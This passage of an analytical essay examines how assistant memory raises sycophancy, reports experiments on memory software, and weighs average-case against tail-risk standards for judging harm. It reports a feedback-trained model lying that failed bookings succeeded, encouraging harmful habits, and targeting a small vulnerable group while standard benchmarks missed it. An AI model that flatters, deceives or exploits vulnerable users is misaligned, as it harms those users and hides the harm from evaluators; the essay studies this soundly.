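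Answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure is high because some questions lead a model towards the claim even without a saved note. Answers relied on the claim more often when the agent had saved it in all 32 combinations of model and program.

The agents, not the researchers, chose which claims to save, so part of this gap could reflect the kind of claim an agent finds worth saving. The gap falls from 32.5 points to 28.4 when comparing runs of the same task, and to 25.3 when comparing runs of the same model and program, so most of it remains in either case. The agents also couldn't have been drawing on the first conversation itself, because it was erased and only the files could carry anything into the second session.

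Agents often made the claim stronger when they saved it. In 38.8% of runs, they gave it more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing rule. In 25%, the saved note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Agents also relied on the claim when the new questions concerned a different domain, in 43.4% of runs if they had saved it and 17.8% if they had not.

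Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The researchers point out that saving a claim multiplies the failure rate of the latest models by 2.4, compared with 1.6 for their predecessors. But the increase in percentage points shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0. The ratio grew because the newer models rarely fail when no claim is saved.

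The program around the model can matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 20.7% with OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 did far better with Hermes-Agent. An evaluator who tested either model in only one program could have misjudged how it performs in the other program.

### How far better notes help

If the problem comes partly from how the software writes notes, changing the software should reduce it. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the memory system that had done worst. They also tested how well each version answered questions about long past conversations, because a system could also prevent flattery by forgetting everything.

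| Version | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Accuracy on recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also cover the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as standard notes but recorded what both sides had said. They cut sycophancy on the moral dilemmas by more than two thirds without hurting recall, although the rate was still about twice that of a model reading the full conversation. The profiles that raised sycophancy so much in the MIT and Penn State study were also summaries, but of the user rather than the conversation.

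Neither of the two better versions is ready for a product. The summaries can't reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would accumulate over a long relationship. The notes that covered the assistant's replies often attributed the assistant's correction to the user, as though the user had held both views at once.

Filtering out notes that seem irrelevant can also reduce sycophancy, but it can remove helpful memories too. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only notes whose text resembled the question closely enough. Their strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory at all. Using a language model to select the notes preserved most of the benefit of memory but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Relevance is a poor filter for notes like the one about Owen's lost job,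 because the note is relevant to his question even when the assistant uses it to flatter him rather than to warn him. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether agents can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as each situation requires.

Mao and colleagues tested whether users can repair the notes themselves, using one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user took back the claim in conversation after the agent had saved it, the failure rate with Hermes-Agent fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. When the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, the rate fell to 30.3%, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files after two rounds of such requests. Timing probably explains why retraction had so little effect here, while sycophancy with Mem0 fell sharply once the user had accepted a correction. In the Mem0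 test, the user accepted the correction before the system wrote its notes.

A strong instruction not to save the claim, given before the agent could write anything, worked about as well as editing the note afterwards. With Hermes-Agent, the instruction prevented about nine saves and six failures per hundred runs. Failure was 32.5 percentage points more likely in runs where the agent saved the claim. If preventing a save lowered the chance of failure by that much, nine fewer saves would explain only about three of the six prevented failures. The instruction probably also improved the notes the agents still wrote, which overstated the user's claim less often than before.

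### Learning from the users who approve

The experiments so far did not change the models' weights. A company can also train a model on its users' reactions, and in 2024 researchers showed how this could teach a model to treat a few users badly and everyone else well.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this cycle until ratings stopped rising.

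In the first experiments, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win that user's approval. The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drinking, theft and violence. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could sell medication from work and replace it once she won, the model called her plan clever and advised her on the inventory.

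Real users are not all like this, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Gameable users had traits such as trusting the chatbot too much, and the others were independent. The model received each user's traits in a block of background information, labeled "AI Memory" in the paper's examples. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

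Some made-up ratings show why the training process leads there.

| What the model does | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Gives everyone harmful advice | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Gives harmful advice only to gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Harming everyone would sharply lower the average rating. Harming only the gameable users, who make up 2% of the total, would raise it by 2% × (9 − 4), or 0.1 points, compared with treating everyone well. If the gameable share is *g*, the gain is *g* × (9 − 4), which is positive for any *g* above zero. A developer watching the average would see satisfaction rise slightly.

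This works only if the model can tell the two groups apart. Let *q* be the probability that a particular user is gameable, given everything in the model's context. With the same ratings, harmful advice gains 5 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it pays when

5*q* > 6(1 − *q*), or *q* > 6/11 ≈ 55%.

Starting from a 2% chance that a user is gameable, the model needs evidence about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others before targeting that user gains more than it loses. One message will rarely supply that evidence, but a memory store might, for instance if it records that the user follows the assistant's advice without question.

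The cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one variation, the groups differed only in their favorite color, and the model learned to harm users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, possibly because it was more careful with gullible users at first. In another variation, the two groups started with identical messages, and the model had to work out from the conversation who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. So a model can learn to target people without stored notes, but less accurately.

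Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language on the model from the 2% experiment, and it scored no differently from the original model. The benchmarks probably missed the harmful behavior because their questions did not contain the cues that set it off.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful often helped, but in the booking experiment the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead.

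### What the simulation leaves open

The 2% was an assumption of the experiment, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The researchers trained on simulated users, as training on real ones would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The simulated users fell into two distinct groups, whereas a real person might welcome bad advice about gambling and reject it about medication.

The training method may also have made targeting easier. The model imitated only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations (about 6%), so a group making up 2% of users could in principle supply a third of the examples if its ratings were high enough. A company that trained its model on a broader selection of feedback might give such users much less influence, although people who volunteer ratings are not typical users.

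Model size doesn't seem to explain the results. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior in the experiments where every user was gameable. Even the largest of these is small by commercial standards, and a large developer would have more safeguards than the ones tested here.

Other research supports parts of the mechanism. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead paid raters about whether an answer is correct. Paid raters are harder to target individually, since the model usually knows nothing about them. Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with potential for distortion, which suggests that some real feedback rewards the wrong replies. This finding doesn't show that a commercial model has learned to identify the users who give such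 feedback.

### The coincidence of April 2025

Some ChatGPT users reportedly began having delusions and breakdowns in spring 2025, soon after the memory upgrade of 10 April. The experiments make a connection to the upgrade plausible. But in late April, OpenAI also released a more flattering version of GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days. Either change could have made ChatGPT more likely to endorse a delusion, so a cluster of crises that spring would fit both explanations about equally well.

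News reports have further weaknesses as evidence of timing. They don't include the number of users who had no crisis, and coverage of one case encourages other people to come forward. People may also misremember when their trouble began.

A long delusional relationship can develop without cross-session memory. Jain and colleagues cite New York Times reporting on a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula.

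The staggered release offers a better test, because subscribers had the memory upgrade nearly two months before free users. If the flattering model caused the crises, new crises should have become more common among all the users who had it, then less common after OpenAI withdrew it. If memory caused them, the increase should have started among subscribers and continued after the withdrawal.

Suppose that between 10 April and 3 June new crises per 100,000 users rose from 10 to 16 among subscribers and from 6 to 10 among free users. The increase of 4 among free users would reflect whatever changed for everyone, such as the model's manner or the news coverage. The extra 2 among subscribers would be the estimated effect of memory. This comparison accounts for subscribers starting with more crises, but assumes that without the upgrade both groups would have seen the same increase. OpenAI could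 attempt this comparison because it knows who had which version and when, while outsiders have only the dates, which fit both explanations.

### From agreement to harm

The evidence is fairly strong on the narrower question of whether memory affects an assistant's behavior. Changing what an assistant has stored, while keeping the model and the question the same, can make it more sycophantic, and did so in most of the models tested. Memory can therefore contribute to a relationship going wrong as well as record it. The size of the effect varies enormously with the model and the memory software.

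But these experiments measured replies, not their effects on people. Most of the users were fictional, and the 38 students did not live with the consequences of the advice. Whether extra agreement leaves someone worse off depends on what they asked, what they did next and who else they talked to.

An average change in replies is also little help in working out how many users are badly affected. Gemini's 45-point increase could mean that sycophancy rose by 45 points for every student, or by about 68 points for two thirds of them and not at all for the rest. The study would probably have missed rarer reactions. If memory seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a sample of 38 would have had less than a 4% chance of including one such user. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model did treat a small group of users badly, but the researchers chose the size of that group in advance.

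To measure the group's real size, a company could randomly switch memory on for some new accounts and off for others, then count the harmful relationships in each set after a year. The difference would be memory's *excess harm*, the harm beyond what the same kinds of people suffer with an assistant without memory. Comparing users who turn memory off with those who leave it on would not be enough, because anyone wary enough to change the setting probably differs from other users in how much they trust the assistant.

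## Choosing between the average and the tail

Even a perfectly run experiment would show the company that most people did well and a few did badly. The average-case and tail standards are rules for judging the assistant from such mixed results, and writing them as formulas shows where they disagree.

### Four ways to score the same relationships

For each relationship *i* from 1 to *N*, x_i is how much better or worse off the relationship left people than they would have been without the assistant. A positive x_i is a benefit and a negative one is a harm, including harm to people other than the user. In practice x_i is an estimate, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without the assistant.

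The average-case standard uses the mean outcome:

μ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N

A tail standard can use the share of relationships beyond a severity threshold *s*:

T(s) = (number of relationships with x_i ≤ −s) / N

If *s* is the level at which harm becomes serious, T(s) is the share of harmful relationships. A tail standard can instead use the *worst-share average*. The evaluator sorts the outcomes from worst to best, picks a fraction α, such as 0.1%, and averages the outcomes in that worst fraction:

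W(α) = (x_(1) + x_(2) + … + x_(αN)) / (αN)

Here x_(1) is the worst outcome, x_(2) is the next worst, and αN is the number of relationships in the worst share. Banks apply the same measure to investment losses and call it conditional value at risk.

The fourth rule, a capped mean, combines the two standards. It selects the assistant with the highest μ among those for which

T(s) ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerated rate, the largest share of harmful relationships that the evaluator will accept.

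Suppose two assistants have a million relationships each. Assistant A leaves 99.9% of its users 10 points better off and the rest 1,000 points worse off. Assistant B is more cautious, leaving 99.99% of its users 8 points better off and the rest 1,000 points worse off.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships that end at −1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Outcome for everyone else | +10 | +8 |
| Mean outcome | 8.99 | 7.90 |
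| Share at −1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average over the worst 0.1% | −1,000 | −92.8 |
| Average over the worst 1% | −91 | −2.08 |

A has the higher mean, at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, compared with 0.9999 × 8 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 7.90 for B. But B does better in the worst 0.1% of relationships. For A, these are its 1,000 disasters, which average −1,000. For B, they are 100 disasters and 900 ordinary relationships, which average (100 × −1,000 + 900 × 8) / 1,000 = −92.8.

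The capped mean could select either A or B, depending on τ. If τ is 0.05%, only B passes, so it selects B. If τ is 0.1%, both pass, and it selects A because A has the higher mean.

Which assistant scores better also depends on α. At 0.01% the assistants tie, because each has at least 100 disasters. B leads for every larger share up to about 45%, and A leads beyond that, including at 100%, where the worst-share average equals the mean.

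Each tail measure also misses some differences in harm. T(s) would stay the same if the 100 people harmed by B lost 100,000 points each instead of 1,000. W(α) would fall, but it still averages large harms with small ones, though over fewer people than the overall mean. B would get the same −92.8 if 1,000 people lost 92.8 points each.

Replacing A with B prevents 900 disasters, but ordinary users lose about 1.99 million points in total, or 2,212 points for each disaster prevented. If a disaster took away more than 2,212 points, B would have the better mean as well as the better tail.

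### What the points conceal

The conclusion drawn from the mean therefore depends on the made-up figure of 1,000. One can give that figure a meaning by asking what risks people would take. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain 8 points and a gamble that gives −1,000 with probability *p* and 10 otherwise. Then 8 = 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, so *p* is about 1 in 500. Scoring the disaster at −1,000 means claiming that people would accept up to about a 1-in-500 chance of it to go from 8 points to 10.

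If the disaster scores −2,212, the acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 1,111, which is the extra risk that A carries over B. Comparing the means therefore amounts to asking whether a user would accept an extra 9-in-10,000 chance of disaster for A's better everyday help. Many people might if the disaster were losing a month's pay, but few would accept that added risk of suicide for better recipes. Giving both disasters the same score because both count as "severe harm" hides the most important judgment in the calculation.

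The +10 is as ambiguous as the −1,000. It could mean that everyone's year went slightly better, or that 1% of users gained 1,000 points each, perhaps because the assistant recognized a stroke or talked them out of a ruinous loan, while everyone else gained nothing. In the second case, A rescues about 2,000 more people than B and ruins 900 more. Someone who refuses to trade lives for convenience could not object to A on that ground, because the benefits are as serious as the harms.

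Asking users to score their own outcomes would not settle the matter. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) describes gradual harm in which an assistant changes what a person feels and wants, until the new responses seem to the person like their own. A user who has lost interest in his friends may truthfully report that he doesn't miss them. His friends are harmed too, so x_i should also cover effects on people other than the user, such as a sister who has stopped expecting him to call.

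### The case for the average

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for judging by the mean. He considered a person who must choose between two situations, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chooses. The essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes the 1955 passage in which he concludes that she should rank them by the mean of everyone's utilities, because that mean is her own expected utility.

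Such a chooser would see A as a 99.9% chance of +10 and a 0.1% chance of −1,000. A's expected value is 8.99 and B's is 7.90, so she would pick A. Because she doesn't know which user she will be, she has to consider impartially both the people A harms and the other 999,000.

If the points come from the gambles people would accept, they already reflect people's caution. A sensible person might turn A down because she wouldn't gamble with her life for two points, but then the disaster is worse than −2,212 for her, and the mean also favors B.

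This reply works only if choices between gambles define the points. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* raises this problem for a related theorem of Harsanyi's, which shows that moral evaluation must track the total of certain utility numbers. The theorem may not support utilitarianism at all unless those numbers are connected to well-being. A reckless user might happily take a 1-in-500 chance of ruin, but that willingness doesn't make the ruin any less severe if it happens.

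The average-case standard also has practical arguments in its favor, most obviously the size of the benefits. Two points seem trivial for one person, but they add up to nearly two million over a million relationships, and ChatGPT has hundreds of times that many users. Caution also hurts people with few alternatives, such as the user whose saved note recorded that doctors were hard to reach and money was short. A more guarded assistant might have told that user to see a doctor.

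Large populations also contain many people who would be in trouble whatever product they used. Suppose that, among a million people, 4,000 would suffer a catastrophe in a given year without the assistant. The assistant prevents 3,000 of these catastrophes and causes 1,000 new ones, so the total falls by half, to 2,000. It could fail a tail standard that counts harmful relationships, because it has 1,000 of them, but it would easily pass one that compares how many people end up badly off with and without it.

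People who would judge the assistant by its average user can fairly ask why we should accept 2,000 extra catastrophes to limit harmful relationships. A developer could also meet the limit by turning away everyone with a history of depression, although most of them might have benefited. People who would judge it by its worst relationships can reply that rescuing one person does not entitle the assistant to ruin another, but this claim about what the assistant owes each user needs its own argument.

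Speed limits provide another argument for aggregation, the practice of adding up benefits and harms across people. Norcross (1997) points out in *Comparing Harms* that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and that the main drawback would be inconvenience. Most people still don't think the government is obliged to impose one. They seem to accept that enough convenience can outweigh some deaths, even if they recoil from the idea when someone states it directly.

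He also shows that that idea is hard to reject consistently. A large enough number of mutilations seems worse than one death, a larger number of some lesser injury seems worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some finite number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who refuses that conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over.

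*Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), also by Norcross, gives a shorter argument based on risk. He assumes that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five people on average. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache. Millions of people already accept a small risk of death to relieve a headache when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

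### The case for the tail

The speed limit shows that people tolerate some trades between lives and convenience, but it does not show whether they are right to, or whether a company may make such trades for its users. The philosopher John Rawls, among others, objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) explains the objection as the charge that utilitarianism adds up benefits and burdens as if they all belonged to one entity. Averaging A's million outcomes into a mean of 8.99 treats a ruined user as though the other users' gains had compensated her.

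T. M. Scanlon's contractualism asks what can be justified to each person, rather than adding up everyone's gains and losses. An act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's example, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the rescuers should stop the broadcast.

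The choice between A and B has a similar structure if B's 100 victims would also have been harmed under A. Choosing B over A then leaves nobody more than two points worse off, while choosing A over B leaves 900 people over 1,000 points worse off each. If the two assistants harm different people, the strongest complaints are about equally strong on both sides. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Scanlon lets the number of complaints break such ties. That favors B here, since there are 1,000 complaints against A and 100 against B.

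Adding up risks also seems different from adding up conveniences. Steuwer reports Michael Otsuka's argument that a small risk spread over millions of people can add up to the death of one actual person. A's 0.1% risk likewise adds up to 1,000 ruined people, but no single person receives all two million points of extra convenience. Rüger makes a similar point by citing C. S. Lewis's observation that when two people have toothaches, nobody feels twice the pain. The argument is much weaker if the +10 average includes rescued lives, because each rescue also happened to an actual person.

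Scanlon's test is harder to defend when the company could also offer no assistant at all. B ruins 100 people, and nobody would lose more than 8 points if it were withdrawn. If complaints depend on how things turn out, the strongest complaint is against offering B, so the company must not offer B either. The same reasoning would forbid road traffic and most public works. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, explains that judging by outcomes, or *ex post*, makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*, makes it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

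A vaccination case that Rüger takes from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) shows the difference. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Vaccine 2 gives every child an independent 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death.

Under Vaccine 2, at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralyzed leg. The ex post view therefore favors Vaccine 1. Frick's ex ante view discounts each complaint by how unlikely the harm is, and so favors Vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so a parent who cared only about their own child would want it.

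Frick's reasoning also favors A over B if all users face the same risk. Each user can expect 8.99 from A and 7.90 from B, so A is beforehand in the interest of every user, including those it later harms. The ex ante view and the average-case standard agree here, as James's dilemma suggests they might.

Some philosophers look for a position between the two. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that concern for individuals itself supports counting numbers in some conflicts, such as lives against lives, but not in others, such as a life against headaches. An evaluator taking this approach would compare A's disasters with B's disasters and with any lives A saved, and would ignore slightly better recipes. This fits most people's intuitions, but it requires a line between serious and trivial benefits, and Norcross's sequence of injuries challenges that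 requirement most.

A statistical argument for judging by the tail doesn't depend on this moral theory. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that excellent average performance can hide rare, severe failures. When losses are *fat-tailed*, meaning a few extreme cases can dominate the total, the mean is a poor summary of what a safety evaluator cares about. He remarks that most fields of AI might consider a 99.9% success rate, which is A's rate, excellent.

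A's total lead over B is about 1.09 million points, so a larger loss from a single relationship could erase it. If an assistant helped one user carry out a mass killing, the loss might be that large, and the previous month's averages would not have shown the risk. Harm to users themselves is less fat-tailed because a user can lose at most one life. The argument is therefore strongest for harm to other people, and Navaie is mainly concerned with catastrophes on a much larger scale than one relationship.

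Defenders of the average can accept that fat tails make it hard to estimate and still want to add up every case, while putting more effort into estimating the rare ones. Fat tails also make the average loss among the worst share of cases hard to estimate, because it also depends on the size of the largest losses. The share of cases beyond a threshold is more robust, since a loss of a million points counts the same as a loss of a thousand if both pass the threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are.

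### When the notes show who is at risk

So far, A's users have all faced the same risk, and nobody could tell in advance who it would harm. Memory can change both. Anyone who read Owen's notes, for instance, would worry more about him than about Marta.

Suppose that all the disasters fall on 1% of users, 10,000 people whose notes record isolation, debt or a recent crisis. With A, each of them has a 10% chance of disaster and an expected outcome of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 points. With B, the chance is 1% and the expected outcome is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −2.08 points. The other 990,000 users face no risk of disaster and get +10 from A or +8 from B.

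The figures for the vulnerable users are the same as the table's averages over the worst 1%, because the vulnerable group is also 1% of users and contains everyone who comes to harm. If the harm falls within a recognizable group of that size, the average over the worst 1% is therefore what a member of that group can expect before anything has gone wrong.

Harsanyi's chooser still prefers A. She has a 99% chance of a place worth 10 and a 1% chance of a place worth −91, so her expected value is again 8.99. Learning that the risk is unequal makes no difference to her as long as she doesn't know which group she will be in.

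But the person choosing in Harsanyi's argument is imaginary. If all users faced the same risk, A would also be a good bet for each real user. If it then harmed one of them, the company could tell her that A had been a good bet for her when she signed up. That would be false for a user in the vulnerable 1%, and someone who had read her notes could have known it. Harsanyi's argument still holds as an argument about impartiality, but the company cannot justify choosing A by saying it is in every user's interest.

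The same distinction appears in Frick's vaccination case. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose genes identify them in advance. It is likely to result in as many deaths as Vaccine 2, but it is still impermissible on the ex ante view, because those 1,000 children have a full complaint against certain death and nobody can tell them that the vaccine was in their interest. Zameska reports that some philosophers want ex post contractualism to treat equal statistical losses equally, which would probably mean judging Vaccines 2 and 3 alike.

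Frick also considers a version in which only a very expensive test could identify the doomed children. He thinks it permissible to vaccinate without testing, because there are justifiable limits to what society must spend on finding out about each child. An assistant with memory has already collected much of the equivalent information, and the software may put it in the prompt when the model replies, so expense is a weaker reason to ignore it. Privacy is a better reason, since people may reasonably not want a company to search the notes about them for weaknesses. That justifies keeping staff from reading the notes, but a model that already has them in its context should still reply with care.

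If harming identified people is worse than harming unidentified ones, a company can improve its position by not finding out who is at risk. Rüger makes this kind of objection to Frick's theory. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, and someone must choose whether one hostage dies or the other 25 are permanently disfigured, which would lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5.

If the boxes are transparent and Zeta is visible in the fatal one, contractualists save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the fatal box. Killing that box's occupant then has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, compared with about 9.52 for disfiguring the rest, so the ex ante view requires the killing. Rüger cannot see why covering the boxes should make that difference, and concludes that contractualists should judge ex post.

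Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but changes whose prospects count. In Dust, one of Otsuka's cases, a government must release either a hazard over Florida that will make Bob Johnson lose a leg or a dust cloud over California. The cloud will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, so each named Californian seems to have a complaint only about a one-in-40-million chance of death. Steuwer replies that the person with the predisposition already exists and faces certain death, whether or not anyone can name them. That person's complaint is therefore not discounted for improbability, and it outweighs Bob's.

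In Wheel, a roulette wheel picks the victim by pure chance, so no Californian is doomed beforehand. Steuwer accepts the risk, but Otsuka would still spare California. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and fires with a probability of one in 40 million. Each person's risk is the same as in Wheel, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies.

On Steuwer's account, a company gains nothing by refusing to look at the notes, because a user's isolation is a fact about the user whether or not anyone has read about it. Dust is an imperfect match because the predisposition in that case makes death certain, while A's vulnerable users face a 10% chance of disaster. Their complaint is therefore still discounted, but it carries a hundred times the weight it would at a 0.1% risk.

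Steuwer's account also depends heavily on the difference between real chance and ignorance. Chatbots normally pick their words using computer-generated numbers that only imitate chance, and it would be strange if the ethics of a failure depended on how those numbers were generated. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory should avoid relying on them. An evaluator can use the helpful part of Steuwer's view without settling this, by asking whether some users' circumstances already put them at far greater risk than others before the conversation begins.

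Norcross rejects the distinction between known and unknown victims. He compares two laws that each order the execution of two people picked at random from the electoral roll. Under one law they are picked after it passes, and under the other they were picked a few minutes before. It is hard to dispute that the two laws are equally bad, and the comparison shows that anonymity doesn't excuse a wrong. But neither law was ever in its victims' interests, so the comparison doesn't test Frick's claim, which is about risks that everyone had reason to accept.

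Even people who think numbers always count should care that the notes identify vulnerable users, because this makes protection much cheaper. Suppose a third assistant treats the vulnerable 1% as B would and everyone else as A would. It has 100 disasters, like B, and a mean of

(990,000 × 10 + 9,900 × 8 − 100 × 1,000) / 1,000,000 ≈ 9.88

which beats both A and B. The worst-share average over 0.1% is −92.8, the same as B's. If the notes reveal only half of the vulnerable users, the mean is still about 9.43, though the number of disasters rises to 550. Treating another 50,000 users as vulnerable by mistake would lower the mean by only 0.1. Much of the conflict between the average and the tail came from having to treat everyone alike, and memory removes that constraint.

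With the third assistant, people may resent being treated as fragile, and saved notes can be wrong or out of date. The vulnerable 1% still have an expected value of −2.08, so on these figures they would be better off with no assistant. A product could therefore pass both the mean and the cap and still be expected to leave a group the company can recognize worse off.

Focusing on recognizable groups can also miss most of the harm. If the other 990,000 users each had a 0.2% chance of disaster, they would suffer 1,980 disasters, nearly twice as many as the vulnerable group. Public health researchers call this conflict between helping the greater number and helping those most at risk the prevention paradox. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism captures many intuitions about the paradox but may not fit them all.

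Frick's theory has a similar limit. In his mining case, a rescue fund can either save Jones, who is trapped and will otherwise die, or reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 future workers. Frick would save Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 workers, the safety work would save 20 on average, and he concedes that his theory goes too far in still favoring Jones. A company might therefore owe special effort to a user it knows is in danger, but that would not justify spending its whole safety budget on her and ignoring a small risk to everyone else.

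Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. In the example, that would give some weight to the 9,000 vulnerable users of A who faced a 10% risk of disaster but escaped it, and who count simply as satisfied users under the tail measures.

### Random failure and failure that follows weakness

All four formulas use only the list of outcomes, so none of them changes if users swap places in it. Two assistants could both have A's results. One fails at random, with the same 0.1% risk for everyone. The other flatters users more when its notes about them show more weakness, and all its victims come from the vulnerable 1%. The two assistants have the same means, harmful shares and worst-share averages.

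The two models are not equally aligned, even though their victims are equally badly off and someone who cares only about outcomes could say that the products did equal harm. The assistant that fails at random generally serves every user's interests and occasionally makes an error, while the one that flatters weakness predictably fails a particular set of users, because those notes make the harmful reply more likely. This judgment doesn't require the model to intend to exploit people. Williams and colleagues found with simulated users that training on approval can produce such a pattern.

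The difference also matters for predicting harm. If the product becomes popular with lonely people and the vulnerable share rises from 1% to 10%, the random assistant still harms 0.1% of its users, but the flattering one harms 1%. Longer memory could raise that rate further by giving the model more evidence of weakness to respond to. An evaluator who approved both assistants at 0.1% would know very little about how much harm they would do as their user base changed.

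Harm can also fall mainly on vulnerable people when the assistant treats everyone the same. If it gives every user the same cheerful advice about fasting, people with eating disorders will suffer most. Dust has this structure, since the cloud covers all of California but who dies depends on the predisposition. An assistant whose replies get worse for vulnerable users would be more like a government that released the dust only where the predisposed person lived. Uniformly bad advice is weaker evidence than such replies of a flaw in how the model responds to vulnerability. But if the assistant's notes mention a user's eating disorder and it gives the same advice anyway, it has still failed to use information it had.

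So it would be wrong to require that a user's weaknesses never affect the reply. A good doctor is more careful with a frail patient, and the third assistant did better than A and B because it adjusted its conduct. What matters is the direction of the adjustment. For the same question, notes that reveal a vulnerability should not make a harmful reply more likely:

P(harmful reply | question, notes that show the vulnerability) ≤ P(harmful reply | question, notes that do not)

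The evaluator has to judge "harmful" by the user's circumstances, since encouragement to fast may be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. A capped mean does not enforce this condition, because an assistant could seriously harm a small enough group through flattery and stay below the cap. The cap is still needed, because an assistant that failed everyone equally often would satisfy the condition. The most defensible standard is therefore a capped mean that also requires the assistant to meet this condition and to leave every group it can recognize as vulnerable better off, in expectation, than they would be without it.

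## Testing for harm that few relationships show

To apply that standard, an evaluator needs evidence that harmful relationships are rarer than the cap. Ordinary safety tests give a model single prompts and count bad replies. For harm that builds over months, each trial should be a whole relationship, simulated or sampled from real use, with memory switched on. The evaluator then decides whether the assistant left anyone seriously worse off.

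### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and finds no harmful relationship. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Bounding the rate at 1 in 20,000 therefore takes 60,000 relationships with no harm found in any of them. At 300 conversations each, that is 18 million conversations, twelve times as many as Sharma and colleagues analyzed for their study of Claude.

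A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 95,000 relationships to support the same claim. An assistant that harms 1 user in 100,000 is at one-fifth of the limit, but a test of 60,000 relationships would still find at least one harmful relationship about 45% of the time. One failure therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is over the limit, but it is a reason to extend the test.

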